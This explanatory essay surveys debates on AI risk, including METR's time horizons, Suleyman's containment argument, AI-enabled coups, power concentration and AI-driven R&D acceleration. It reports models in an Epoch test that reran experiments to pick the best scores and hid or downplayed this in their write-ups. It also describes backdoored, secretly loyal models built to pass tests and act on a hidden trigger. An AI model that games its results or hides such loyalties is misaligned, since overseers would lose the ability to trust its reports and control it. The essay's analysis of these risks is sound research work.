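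METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work by itself, and that models are usually several times faster than humans on the tasks they can complete. The human times come from contractors who are new to the project, so an employee who knows the code well might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner. The tasks also come with clear instructions and criteria for success, which most jobs don't.

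In one of several outside checks, *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the measure to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. An error of that size equals only about four months of progress at the current rate.

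*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to show that tasks taking humans 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes, but that difficulty rose steadily beyond 30 minutes. A tenfold increase in the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the earlier progress less impressive, but it doesn't explain the rise since March 2025, which started from a time horizon of about an hour.

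The choice of tasks matters more. In January, METR (2026) revised its set of tasks, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The current estimate of about 110 days uses yet another set, so some of the apparent speed-up may come from the change. Even a doubling time of 165 days means a more than fourfold increase every year.

METR's figures may also be a poor guide to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of the METR trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. If AI were improving as fast at real work as it is on the tests, a 33-fold gap would amount to about 18 months of progress. Naam argues that it is improving more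 slowly at real work, and that the gap is therefore growing.

In METR's tests, models also did worse on tasks where success depends on judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The tests may be more informative about containment than the office data, because breaking into a computer and improving many kinds of code both have checkable results. "Hyper-evolution" therefore describes AI well in some areas where Suleyman fears it, but less well in the economy as a whole. Of AI's features, speed also has the least precedent among the technologies governments have tried to control. Nuclear weapons and telephones changed over decades. Cryptography changed faster, and export controls on it failed.

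### What reviewers said, and what Suleyman says now

The reviewers liked the account of the problem in *The Coming Wave* more than its proposed solutions. Mitcham and Fuchs point out that the first chapter is titled "Containment Is Not Possible" and the second-to-last "Containment Must Be Possible". The final chapter sets out ten steps, including a huge safety research programme, audits, export controls to buy time, a state that builds technology itself, and international treaties. Suleyman also wants critics to help build AI, companies to value things besides profit, and researchers and the public to support containment.

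Mitcham and Fuchs call many of these proposals "deeply naive and unrealistic". Suleyman wants an Apollo programme for AI safety, but they cite the economist Richard Nelson's contrast between putting a man on the moon and lifting people out of poverty. The moon landing was a hard engineering problem with an agreed goal. Making AI safe everywhere also requires people with conflicting interests to cooperate, and it has no endpoint that everyone would recognise as success. Mitcham and Fuchs also doubt that any country or international body could detect dangerous AI projects worldwide.

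They add that professional historians would find the metaphor of a wave simplistic. People choose which technologies to fund, buy and restrict, whereas a wave arrives whatever they decide. Suleyman partly agrees, since he writes in the excerpt that decisions "at the source" can still shape what happens. But the metaphor encourages readers to treat the spread of AI as inevitable, which a good argument for his first premise would have to prove.

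Worley thinks the book overstates the threat and neglects the possibility that societies will adapt gradually. Worley finds most of the ten steps "grandiose and largely unattainable" because of the cost and bureaucracy involved, but credits Suleyman with admitting that containment is nearly impossible.

Khooshabeh and Underwood agree with Suleyman about the problem but object to his reliance on the nation-state. They argue that if almost anyone can eventually use American or Chinese advances, no single country can contain the technology, so countries would have to give up some of their sovereignty and cooperate. This is logical, but requiring such cooperation makes the remedy even harder to achieve, as the Soviet Union's reaction to the Baruch Plan suggests.

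Events since then have made Suleyman's view of the hacking threat look stronger than Worley judged it to be. AI agents have broken into real companies, and cheap open-weight models can produce working attacks. Some of the ten steps have also proved more realistic than the reviewers expected. Six companies have promised outside audits, and export controls have limited China's supply of chips, although smugglers get around them. There has been much less progress on the international steps, so the reviewers' doubts about those still seem justified.

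Suleyman now puts more stress on keeping AI under human control. In September 2026 he said that advanced AI could become a "new silicon species" that increasingly competes with human abilities (Eastern Eye, *AI Could Become a ‘New Silicon Species’, Says Mustafa Suleyman*, 2026). He also argued that the way Anthropic trains Claude could make AI impossible to control (Constantin, *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude*, 2026). At the end of November he told Axios that companies should not build AI they can't align (quoted in The News International, *Microsoft executives draw a red line*, 2026).

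Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, gives the fullest account of what Suleyman wants companies to do. In September Microsoft published a code of conduct that puts humans in charge of its models through a clear chain of command. Suleyman called on the leading laboratories to coordinate and to disclose how capable their models are to "responsible third parties". He listed the obstacles, including deciding who would count as neutral and what an evaluator inside a company would do. An Anthropic researcher had estimated a more than 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity, which Suleyman dismissed as an unhelpful way to frame the issue.

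This programme is more modest and more practical than the book's ten steps, but it does not fit well with the book's argument that technologies spread by default. If that is right, coordination between a few leading laboratories would not cover others that will build similar models within months. Herrera reports that Suleyman declined to say whether Microsoft would join a safety pact. Two weeks later, Microsoft was not among the six signatories of the White House Accord.

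### Ruling without anyone's help

Rulers have always needed other people, who could refuse to cooperate. In March 1920, nationalist troops seized Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor of Germany. Workers went on a general strike, many civil servants ignored the new government's orders, and Kapp fled within days. In August 1991, hardline Soviet officials tried to take power in Moscow, but commanders did not carry out an assault on the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed on its third day.

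Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and has to keep enough of them content or frightened. This limits what any ruler can do. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, argues that sufficiently advanced AI would remove this limit by doing the work of all three groups.

Large projects today depend on persuading many people to take part. 80,000 Hours notes that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and that Amazon needs about 1.5 million. An organisation that could do the same work with AI would not need to convince all those people that its aims were acceptable.

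AI has partial precedents. The printing press replaced scribes and helped shift power from the church to city merchants, and factory machines shifted it from landowners to industrialists. Rulers of some oil-rich countries can fund a government without taxing their citizens much, and some have relied on foreign workers and soldiers. In each case, however, other people still had to do most of the work. Machines replaced one kind of labour at a time, and rulers who rely on foreign soldiers still depend on those soldiers' cooperation.

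If AI could replace soldiers, officials and workers together, it would be a real break with the past, sharper than any in Suleyman's argument. But this depends on abilities that AI doesn't have yet. Davidson and colleagues assume AI that surpasses the best human experts in areas such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. Replacing an army would also take large numbers of reliable robots and drones.

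Nobody knows when that will be possible. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which AI researchers gave even odds that AI could do every human task by 2047, but gave the same odds for the automation of every occupation only by 2116. The two questions are nearly the same, so a gap of almost 70 years suggests that the answers depended heavily on the wording. The survey also predates the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026.

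People could lose influence without a coup. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests largely because they need people to take part. A government that depends on income tax has a reason to want healthy and educated workers. If most of its tax revenue came from AI companies, that reason would weaken. Companies and ministries might replace people with AI simply because their competitors did, and any that refused would lose out.

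Kulveit and colleagues expect these changes to reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing workers could use the money to influence politics and public opinion, and the resulting policies would help them replace more workers. That would make it hard to protect people's economic power through politics.

Pensioners are a useful test of this argument. Most of them neither work nor fight, but rich democracies spend a great deal on them, which suggests that votes can protect people whose labour nobody needs. But votes have never had to protect a population in which almost nobody was needed. Pensioners live among relatives who work, and the soldiers and officials who uphold elections are still human.

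### Three routes to an AI-enabled coup

A head of state could openly build AI systems that are loyal to one person. Davidson and colleagues worry most about the armed forces, where autonomous weapons might replace soldiers and obey a single commander. Most generals would be cautious about this, but they could rush if they feared falling behind another country. A president might also press for military AI that follows presidential orders even when they are illegal. Even without robot soldiers, loyal AI systems in government could run surveillance, censorship and propaganda until the opposition had no chance.

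After such a coup, strikes and civil disobedience might achieve little, because AI could do the strikers' jobs. The new ruler could replace even the people who had supported the coup. Without the threat that dictators today face from their own security chiefs, the regime could be unusually stable.

Hidden loyalty in AI systems would be harder to notice. A company's chief executive could have AI systems trained to behave normally in every test but serve the executive's interests when an opportunity came. If AI systems already did most of the company's research, no other person would need to know. Each generation of systems could then make the next one secretly loyal too, and governments and armies might buy AI that was loyal to the executive.

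Ordinary testing already misses rare behaviour and would be a poor defence against a hidden loyalty in a model, which could stay inactive until triggered by a signal that no inspector would think to try. Finding it would probably require access to the training data and the records of who changed what, which outsiders rarely get.

Some people might instead gain power through exclusive access to the best AI. Senior people in a government or company could use their exclusive models to design weapons, plan strategy, persuade people and break into computers, gaining power until they could take over. Their models would have to be much better than everyone else's. Open-weight models are only months behind the best, so exclusive access doesn't currently last long.

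All three routes require the AI to do what the plotters want. In a shorter post, also called *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar compare a coup with the more familiar fear that AI itself takes over. In both cases, people build superhuman AI and it seizes power, but in a coup it pursues a small group's goals rather than its own. Making AI more obedient could therefore reduce the danger of an AI takeover without reducing that of a coup, unless developers also decide which orders AI should refuse.

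Developers could train AI systems to refuse illegal orders, whoever gives them, which might replace the check that soldiers provide when they refuse to shoot. *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends clear rules for how AI may be used, audits for hidden loyalties, and sharing the most capable systems among several parties. It also recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from multiple independent suppliers, so that no single company's model could take control of everything.

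Coups in established democracies are extremely rare, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges. Wealthy countries would also take years to replace their armies, so officers would have time to object, and they'd have an obvious personal reason to. The argument is therefore more convincing as a warning about what governments should avoid building than as a prediction that someone will build it.

### Could a company overpower a government?

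The writer Ajeya Cotra thinks a single AI company could become a danger to states. The argument in *Could a company overpower nations?* (Cotra, 2026) starts from the need to use AI to defend against AI. Developers already rely on it to fix software flaws as quickly as AI can find them. Auditors may come to need it to counter automated fraud, and police to counter small drones that can hunt people down.

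That kind of dependence is tolerable while several companies offer similar models, because a government can change supplier. It becomes dangerous if AI speeds up AI research enormously, since a lead of a few months would then mean a much larger gap in ability.

METR's time horizon can be used to illustrate this. If horizons double every 3.6 months and progress becomes *s* times faster, a leader that is *L* months ahead has a horizon longer than its rival's by a factor of

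2^(*s* × *L* / 3.6)

| Speed of progress | Three-month lead | Six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Today's | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| Twice today's | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| Five times today's | 18 times | 320 times |
| Ten times today's | 320 times | 100,000 times |

A three-month lead gives an AI company a somewhat better product today, but if progress were ten times faster, the same lead might let the company do things that no rival or government could understand in time. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put recent progress at about twice the earlier rate, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence.

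The table assumes that the rival speeds up too, three or six months later, so it would still reach the leader's present level after the same delay. The lead matters if the leader could do something irreversible in the meantime.

Cotra describes two ways it might. If the army and police relied on AI that the company had trained to obey its chief executive, the government would in effect be staffed by foreign agents. Alternatively, the company could keep its best models to itself and use them to develop weapons that threatened the American military.

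A company has weaknesses that a state doesn't. Its data centres stand on land a government controls and need constant electricity, and most of its chips come from Taiwan. A reader named Linch replied to Cotra that the government is much more likely to take over the AI companies, partly or fully, and then decide what their models are loyal to. Linch added that this would also risk concentrating power.

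Cotra considers keeping several companies at the same level, but notes that a close race leaves each less time for safety. She prefers two rules instead. Companies would have to sell any model they use internally, so that none could keep a secret advantage. They would also have to train models to obey the law rather than the company, with controls to stop the chief executive from secretly changing this. A third party would need to verify that companies follow both rules.

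The rule about selling internal models would reduce the leader's power, but it would also give outsiders, including criminals, each new ability sooner. Someone mainly worried about Suleyman's problem would want companies to hold dangerous models back for longer.

### A 23% chance that a few people control the future

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), published in Forethought's newsletter, estimates about a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people will end up controlling the future.

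The 23% estimate assumes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, arrives this century. It also assumes that developers solve the alignment problem, so that AI reliably does what the people in control of it intend. Someone who thought there was a 40% chance of both would put the chance of power becoming concentrated in these scenarios at about 9% (0.4 × 23%). The estimate leaves out other scenarios in which power could become concentrated.

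The figure combines the writer's gut estimate for each route with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Breaking a question into parts can expose inconsistencies and shows readers where they disagree, but it doesn't supply evidence, and there are no past cases to check the result against. The ranges around the figures are wide, so 23% is best read as unlikely, but far too likely to ignore.

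The ranking of the routes is more useful than the total risk, because readers can examine the reasons for the ranking. Most of the risk involves a head of government. The two routes that add the most risk are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI, and the elected leader of a democracy working with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader add about 8 percentage points, roughly a third of the total.

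nonplus gives company leaders a lower share mainly because they would have to get past their own government, which can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. The means are real. A president already commands an army and can send police to a data centre. But the American government had to learn from OpenAI that the company's agents had broken into Hugging Face, so it may not see a dangerous ability in time. If governments stay that poorly informed, the company routes deserve more than 8%.

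The autocracy route also has an obstacle. China would have to overcome its large shortage of AI chips, or find much more efficient methods, to overtake the United States by enough to matter.

An alliance between an elected leader and a company avoids both problems. The leader has legal authority and armed forces, and the company has the best models and the staff who understand them. It would also remove the outside check that limits each of them today, because the government would have little reason to stop the company.

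### How AI could spread and concentrate power at once

Suleyman's argument implies that dangerous abilities will spread, while the argument about human cooperation implies that power will concentrate in a few hands. Both could happen if causing harm and holding power require different things. A criminal needs only a good enough model, and gets one some months after the leading developer does. A group that wants to control a country needs either a model far better than anyone else's or enough compute to run AI systems in place of a large workforce.

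Two further conditions would keep power concentrated while abilities spread. Ownership of chips would have to stay as concentrated as it is now, and governments and companies would have to largely replace people with AI. Any human soldiers and civil servants who remained could still refuse orders, however good the models became.

In some circumstances, only one of the two predictions could come true. A group with a large enough lead could shut down other people's AI, which would stop AI from spreading. If other groups instead caught up within days and chips became cheap and plentiful, nobody could rely on exclusive access to the best models for long.

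If AI spreads widely, fear of misuse could also lead to concentrated power. If thousands of people could build a dangerous virus, voters might accept surveillance that they would reject today, and those running it would gain power over everyone else. Suleyman favours a stronger state as the remedy, while Forethought estimates that most of the risk of rule by a few people comes from routes that involve a head of government.

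A ruler who wants obedient AI soldiers and officials needs AI that can do those jobs and a way to control whom it obeys, but doesn't need a better model than everyone else. An open-weight model would be easy to retrain to obey the ruler. If such models became good enough to do those jobs, dozens of governments could have them within a year. The technology would then have spread around the world, as Suleyman predicts, and each of those countries' rulers would need the consent of fewer people.

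## What do those who doubt the capability claims say, and how have their objections held up?

Doubts about AI's abilities, even if they are right, weaken some fears about AI much more than others. A ruler would need far more capable systems than exist today to replace soldiers and officials with AI, but a company can already withhold information from regulators.

The doubters make four quite different objections, and few people hold all of them:

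1. AI systems are much less able than their makers say.
2. The systems are able, but society will take decades to change in response.
3. AI will not take over AI research soon, so progress will not suddenly accelerate.
4. Warnings of extreme danger mainly serve the AI companies.

### Are the systems less able than claimed?

Pre-training teaches a language model to predict text, so the model can learn to write fluently whether or not what it writes is true. In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues called such models "stochastic parrots" for stringing together likely words without reference to meaning. A year later the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that deep learning, the method behind these models, was "hitting a wall". He thought that more data and compute would not make the models reason reliably, and that developers would have to combine them with software that follows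 explicit rules.

Williams (2026), a philosopher who broadly sympathises with the sceptics, compares predictions like these with what happened in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*. The comparison does not favour the sceptics. In a 2022 tournament, forecasters with proven records gave AI a 2.3% chance of achieving a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. AI achieved that score in July 2025.

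A forecaster who gives events a 2.3% chance should expect about one in 43 of them to happen, so that miss proves little by itself. The results of 2026 are harder to dismiss. AI produced a computer-checked proof that solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical questions that each carry a $1 million prize. In November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, another problem on the list and perhaps the best known in mathematics. Nobody had written these proofs before, so the models can't have been repeating them.

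Williams also notes that AI systems found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software this year. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) reports that AI developers increasingly use AI to write code, write tests for it and check it.

Marcus was partly right about how to improve the models, though. Much of the progress since 2024 came from reinforcement learning and giving models tools, not only from larger pre-training runs. A proof checker, for example, is the kind of rule-following software that Marcus said neural networks would need. Larger pre-training runs may have reached the limit he predicted, but developers found ways around it faster than his prediction implied.

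Some former sceptics now think the doubters' record discredits them altogether. In *Yes, you should panic about AI*, Bregman (2026) admits he once agreed with critics who called AI "a con" and ChatGPT "spicy autocomplete", and believed the analyst Ed Zitron, who kept predicting that AI wouldn't get any better. Bregman now prefers to listen to the people who warned of catastrophe, because their forecasts have been more accurate.

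That goes too far, because Bregman compares some of the worst predictions on one side with some of the best on the other. The successful forecasts were also mostly about what AI would be able to do. Someone can be right about that and still be wrong about what happens next, and it is too early to judge the forecasts of disaster.

The objection that survives is about future systems. Cal Newport, a computer scientist, argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis by an AI can't refute this, because a system may be superb at mathematics and still be poor at running a ministry. Models are much easier to train on mathematics and hacking, which have answers a computer can check, than on most of a minister's work, which does not.

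The objection has failed for tasks whose results can be checked, including breaking into computers, but it is still plausible for tasks that need judgment.

### How fast does ability change society?

In April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known argument for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that people and institutions decide how the technology is used, and that its effects take decades to arrive. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term doesn't mean unimportant.

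They separate several stages that people often run together. Take an AI system that reads medical scans:

- Researchers develop a method that makes AI better at interpreting images.
- A company turns the method into an application, such as a product that hospitals can connect to their scanners.
- Hospitals adopt the product, one budget and one committee at a time.
- The health system adapts, by changing how it trains radiologists, who reads which scans and who is liable for a mistake.

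Each stage has its own speed limit, and most of the benefit comes at the end. Electricity is the standard example. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but American factories saw large productivity gains only in the 1920s, after they had each replaced one big steam engine with many small motors and rearranged their buildings to suit them.

Simple arithmetic shows why faster invention may change little. If AI makes a share *f* of a process *s* times faster and leaves the rest alone, the new duration as a fraction of the old is

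(1 − *f*) + *f* / *s*

Suppose a new drug takes twelve years, four for discovery and eight for trials. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, the drug still takes 8.4 years. Even instant discovery would only reduce the total to eight.

Current figures on AI in business mostly fit this picture. According to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), a quarter of American businesses use AI, and the share is above 60% in computing and publishing. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53% of American employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily.

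Profits have changed even less. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, the same share as before. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), estimated that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3%, and called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

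The AI companies' sales are evidence against these doubts, since customers evidently find the products worth paying for. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026) calculates that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026.

Both sets of figures can be right, because the revenue started from almost nothing. Anthropic's annualised revenue of $30 billion in early 2026 was about 0.1% of American GDP. If it grew eightfold a year for two more years, it would exceed 6%, enough to show up clearly in the national accounts. Growth that fast would require far more computing power than the industry is on course to build, but the calculation illustrates how quickly a small effect could become large.

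It is also too early to test a prediction about decades. The four years since ChatGPT came out in November 2022 are enough to show that adoption isn't instant, but too few to show whether AI will transform the economy in ten years or in forty. Businesses have taken up AI much faster than factories took up electricity, though they have yet to profit much from it.

In November 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor restated their position with Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, as they launched a non-profit research organisation called STABL. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026), they call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects.

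Kapoor and colleagues place their view on a chart with two axes, one for taking AI's potential seriously and one for taking the obstacles to its effects seriously. Many AI executives take only the potential seriously and expect superintelligence to remove the obstacles. Kapoor and colleagues put some of the industry's fiercest critics in the same corner, since these critics also assume that capabilities decide everything. People who take only the obstacles seriously want to protect existing institutions from change. Kapoor and colleagues take both seriously, so when someone points out that clinical trials take years, they want to ask how to make trials faster.

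The emphasis has shifted since 2025. The original essay said that keeping control of AI did not require "drastic policy interventions" and called the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent. The new one says that adapting to advanced AI will require dramatic institutional change, and it takes recursive self-improvement seriously enough to make measuring it a research priority. The argument now depends less on AI being limited, though this isn't a reversal, since the first essay already compared AI to electricity.

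Slow adoption is less reassuring about misuse than about jobs. A hospital has to satisfy its regulators, insurers and staff before it uses a new AI system, while a criminal can start using it the same day. The same obstacles slow defenders, who have to test and install a fix on every machine. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want policy to centre on resilience, the ability to withstand misuse.

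The companies that build AI also face few of these obstacles. Their staff understand the tools, and no regulator has to approve a new way of writing code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic adds that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

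### Can AI do AI research?

Recursive self-improvement would need AI to do the research that makes AI better. AISI's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, reports that AI agents write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments, and that in some projects they also propose ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. AISI sees reasons why progress could slow as well as speed up.

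Sceptics think the last part of the work that humans still do will be hard to replace. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, Naam (2026) argues against a sudden takeoff. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* reports on a July 2025 workshop where experts disagreed about how far automation could go. It also discusses what evidence might settle the matter, some of which now exists.

#### Epoch AI's test of invention

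*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which a model had to invent a training method as good as SDPO, a method human researchers had recently published that trains a model on lessons from its own mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 took the test without having seen the SDPO paper. Each got 3,000 hours of chip time and a strong existing method to improve on, but no internet access, and had to do everything from thinking of an idea to analysing the results.

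On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it also made training much slower, and at equal running time it achieved 15%. Even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Epoch AI's full report puts Fable 5's gain at 2%, which amounts to no improvement.

Both models made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs and picked the best scores. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will be about 1.5 points too high on average. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. A human would therefore have to check everything, which removes part of the benefit of delegating the work.

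By the time Epoch published, newer models were available that had probably been trained on the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning where the idea came from. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it too, but gave up after some failed experiments. Neither fully matched the original, so the models had difficulty implementing a good idea as well as coming up with one.

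The test set a high standard. SDPO is a success that somebody chose to publish, and most human researchers with the same 3,000 hours of chip time would probably not have invented it either. The test also covers only one invention. It shows that these models couldn't do what a good research team had done, but not how they compare with an average team.

#### Agents that wrote papers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra chip time to answer each question and write its own paper. The researchers who had spent months on the same question then marked the agent's paper as conference reviewers would.

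Both papers clearly failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. One reviewer complained that the agent had tried a few signals that didn't work and concluded that no useful signal existed.

The agents managed all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented servers that kept crashing. Before seeing the results, nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, so the group underrated the agents as engineers. It somewhat overrated them as scientists, having given a median 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance.

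Poor judgment caused most of the problems. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents rejected their most ambitious ideas because of small experiments, and finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. The AI reviewer they consulted never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds. The agents kept adding caveats instead of rethinking the work, which left their claims hard to dispute but not very informative.

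Unlike the models in Epoch's test, these agents didn't inflate their results. Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence didn't support them. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced nearly all the same failures, so the problem wasn't limited to one model.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also point to a larger uncertainty about how much progress at the frontier depends on open-ended research. Companies may make much of that progress by improving measurable scores, which AI does well.

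#### What METR found at Anthropic

Evidence from inside Anthropic goes against these doubts. METR's staff spent eleven weeks there, from August to October 2026, examining whether AI was speeding up the company's research. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on training, computing power and the scores of unreleased models. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), they concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the previous pace.

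Most of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's central estimate that Anthropic's models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8, and other analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

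When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests, which would make 1.4 the misleading figure.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the finding.

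METR states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that could help other developers. METR took no payment from Anthropic and could say where the redactions mattered, but readers still have to trust its judgment about material they can't see, including its analysis of what might slow further progress.

#### How much faster are the researchers?

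Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling researchers' speed.

Overall capability depends on algorithms and training compute together. Let *a* be the yearly growth from better algorithms and *c* the yearly growth from more compute, both on a logarithmic scale so that they add up. If total growth doubles while compute grows as before, growth from algorithms has to rise to 2(*a* + *c*) − *c*, so it speeds up by a factor of

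*r* = 2 + *c* / *a*

If compute had been contributing at least half as much as algorithms, but no more than algorithms, *r* is between 2.5 and 3. Cotra widens this to 2 to 3 because of the other uncertainties.

Better algorithms require both researchers' work and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes these matter equally, so that progress is proportional to the square root of each. If experimental compute doesn't grow faster, researchers' output has to rise by a factor of *r*², which is 4 to 9.

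Each improvement makes the next one harder to find, so sustaining a faster pace takes more and more work. Cotra roughly estimates that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers ten times as productive. Staff informally report a figure of about twelve.

This answer depends heavily on the square root. If *r* is 2.5 and progress is proportional to researchers' output to the power *b*, output must increase by a factor of 2.5^(1/*b*), before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

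| Weight of researchers' output (*b*) | Required increase in output |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.7 times |
| 0.5 | 6.3 times |
| 0.3 | 21 times |

Nobody has measured *b* well, so "ten times" is better read as "several times, perhaps many".

#### Can all of this be true?

An AI system can make a researcher much faster without being able to replace one. The failed papers came from agents working alone, while Anthropic's staff choose the questions and abandon the dead ends themselves. The staff also have newer models than the ones used in the two tests.

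The arithmetic of the drug example applies here too. If judgment took up a fifth of the time in a research project and people still had to supply it, AI that did everything else instantly would make the project only five times faster. A tenfold speed-up would require people's remaining work to take no more than a tenth of the original time. So the failures that Kirgis and colleagues found could limit the acceleration, unless AI also gets better at judgment.

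The sceptics are right that AI can't yet do AI research without people. The claim that it makes little difference to research looks doubtful now, although the bottom of METR's range, 1.1 times, is nearly consistent with it. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. One year of partly redacted data from one company is a weak basis for that extrapolation, but the sceptics have even less evidence that progress will slow.

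The dispute also reveals a problem for oversight, because Anthropic writes its own threshold, holds the evidence on whether it has been met, and decides what others may read. Its safety policy sets the threshold at "dramatically accelerated progress", which roughly means that AI has doubled the earlier pace. Anthropic said in a filing for investors that it might soon meet that threshold, while Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its models in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already passed an early-warning threshold.

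### Do warnings of danger serve the companies?

The last objection is about companies' motives for warning of catastrophe. A company that gives such warnings may get rules that it can afford to follow but smaller rivals can't. The warnings also advertise the product by making it sound powerful, and they may draw attention away from ordinary problems such as monopoly, surveillance and lost jobs.

Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, compares a conference on the threats of advanced AI to a church service for someone else's faith, full of "unshakable belief in imagined threats". Robbins (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now*, says that the end of the world is a preoccupation of elites and that most people have bigger problems.

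The companies' lobbying offers a partial test of the accusation, and some of it fits well. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models, and licensing usually favours firms that already have lawyers. Anthropic has argued for strict controls on chip exports to China, which would hold back the developers of the best open-weight models. Anthropic may sincerely believe that the controls make the world safer, but it also competes with those developers.

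The companies have mostly opposed binding rules. A month after Altman's testimony, Time reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken the AI Act. In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, the failed predecessor of SB 53, although it targeted models that cost more than $100 million to train and would have spared small rivals. The bill was a good opportunity for any big company that wanted regulation as a barrier to competitors. In 2025 OpenAI asked the federal government for relief from state AI laws.

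Anthropic is a partial exception. It gave SB 1047 qualified support after the bill was amended, and endorsed SB 53, whose heavier duties fall on large companies like itself. It also proposed a lower compute threshold that it expects to affect itself more than most competitors, which a company that only wanted to burden others would not have done.

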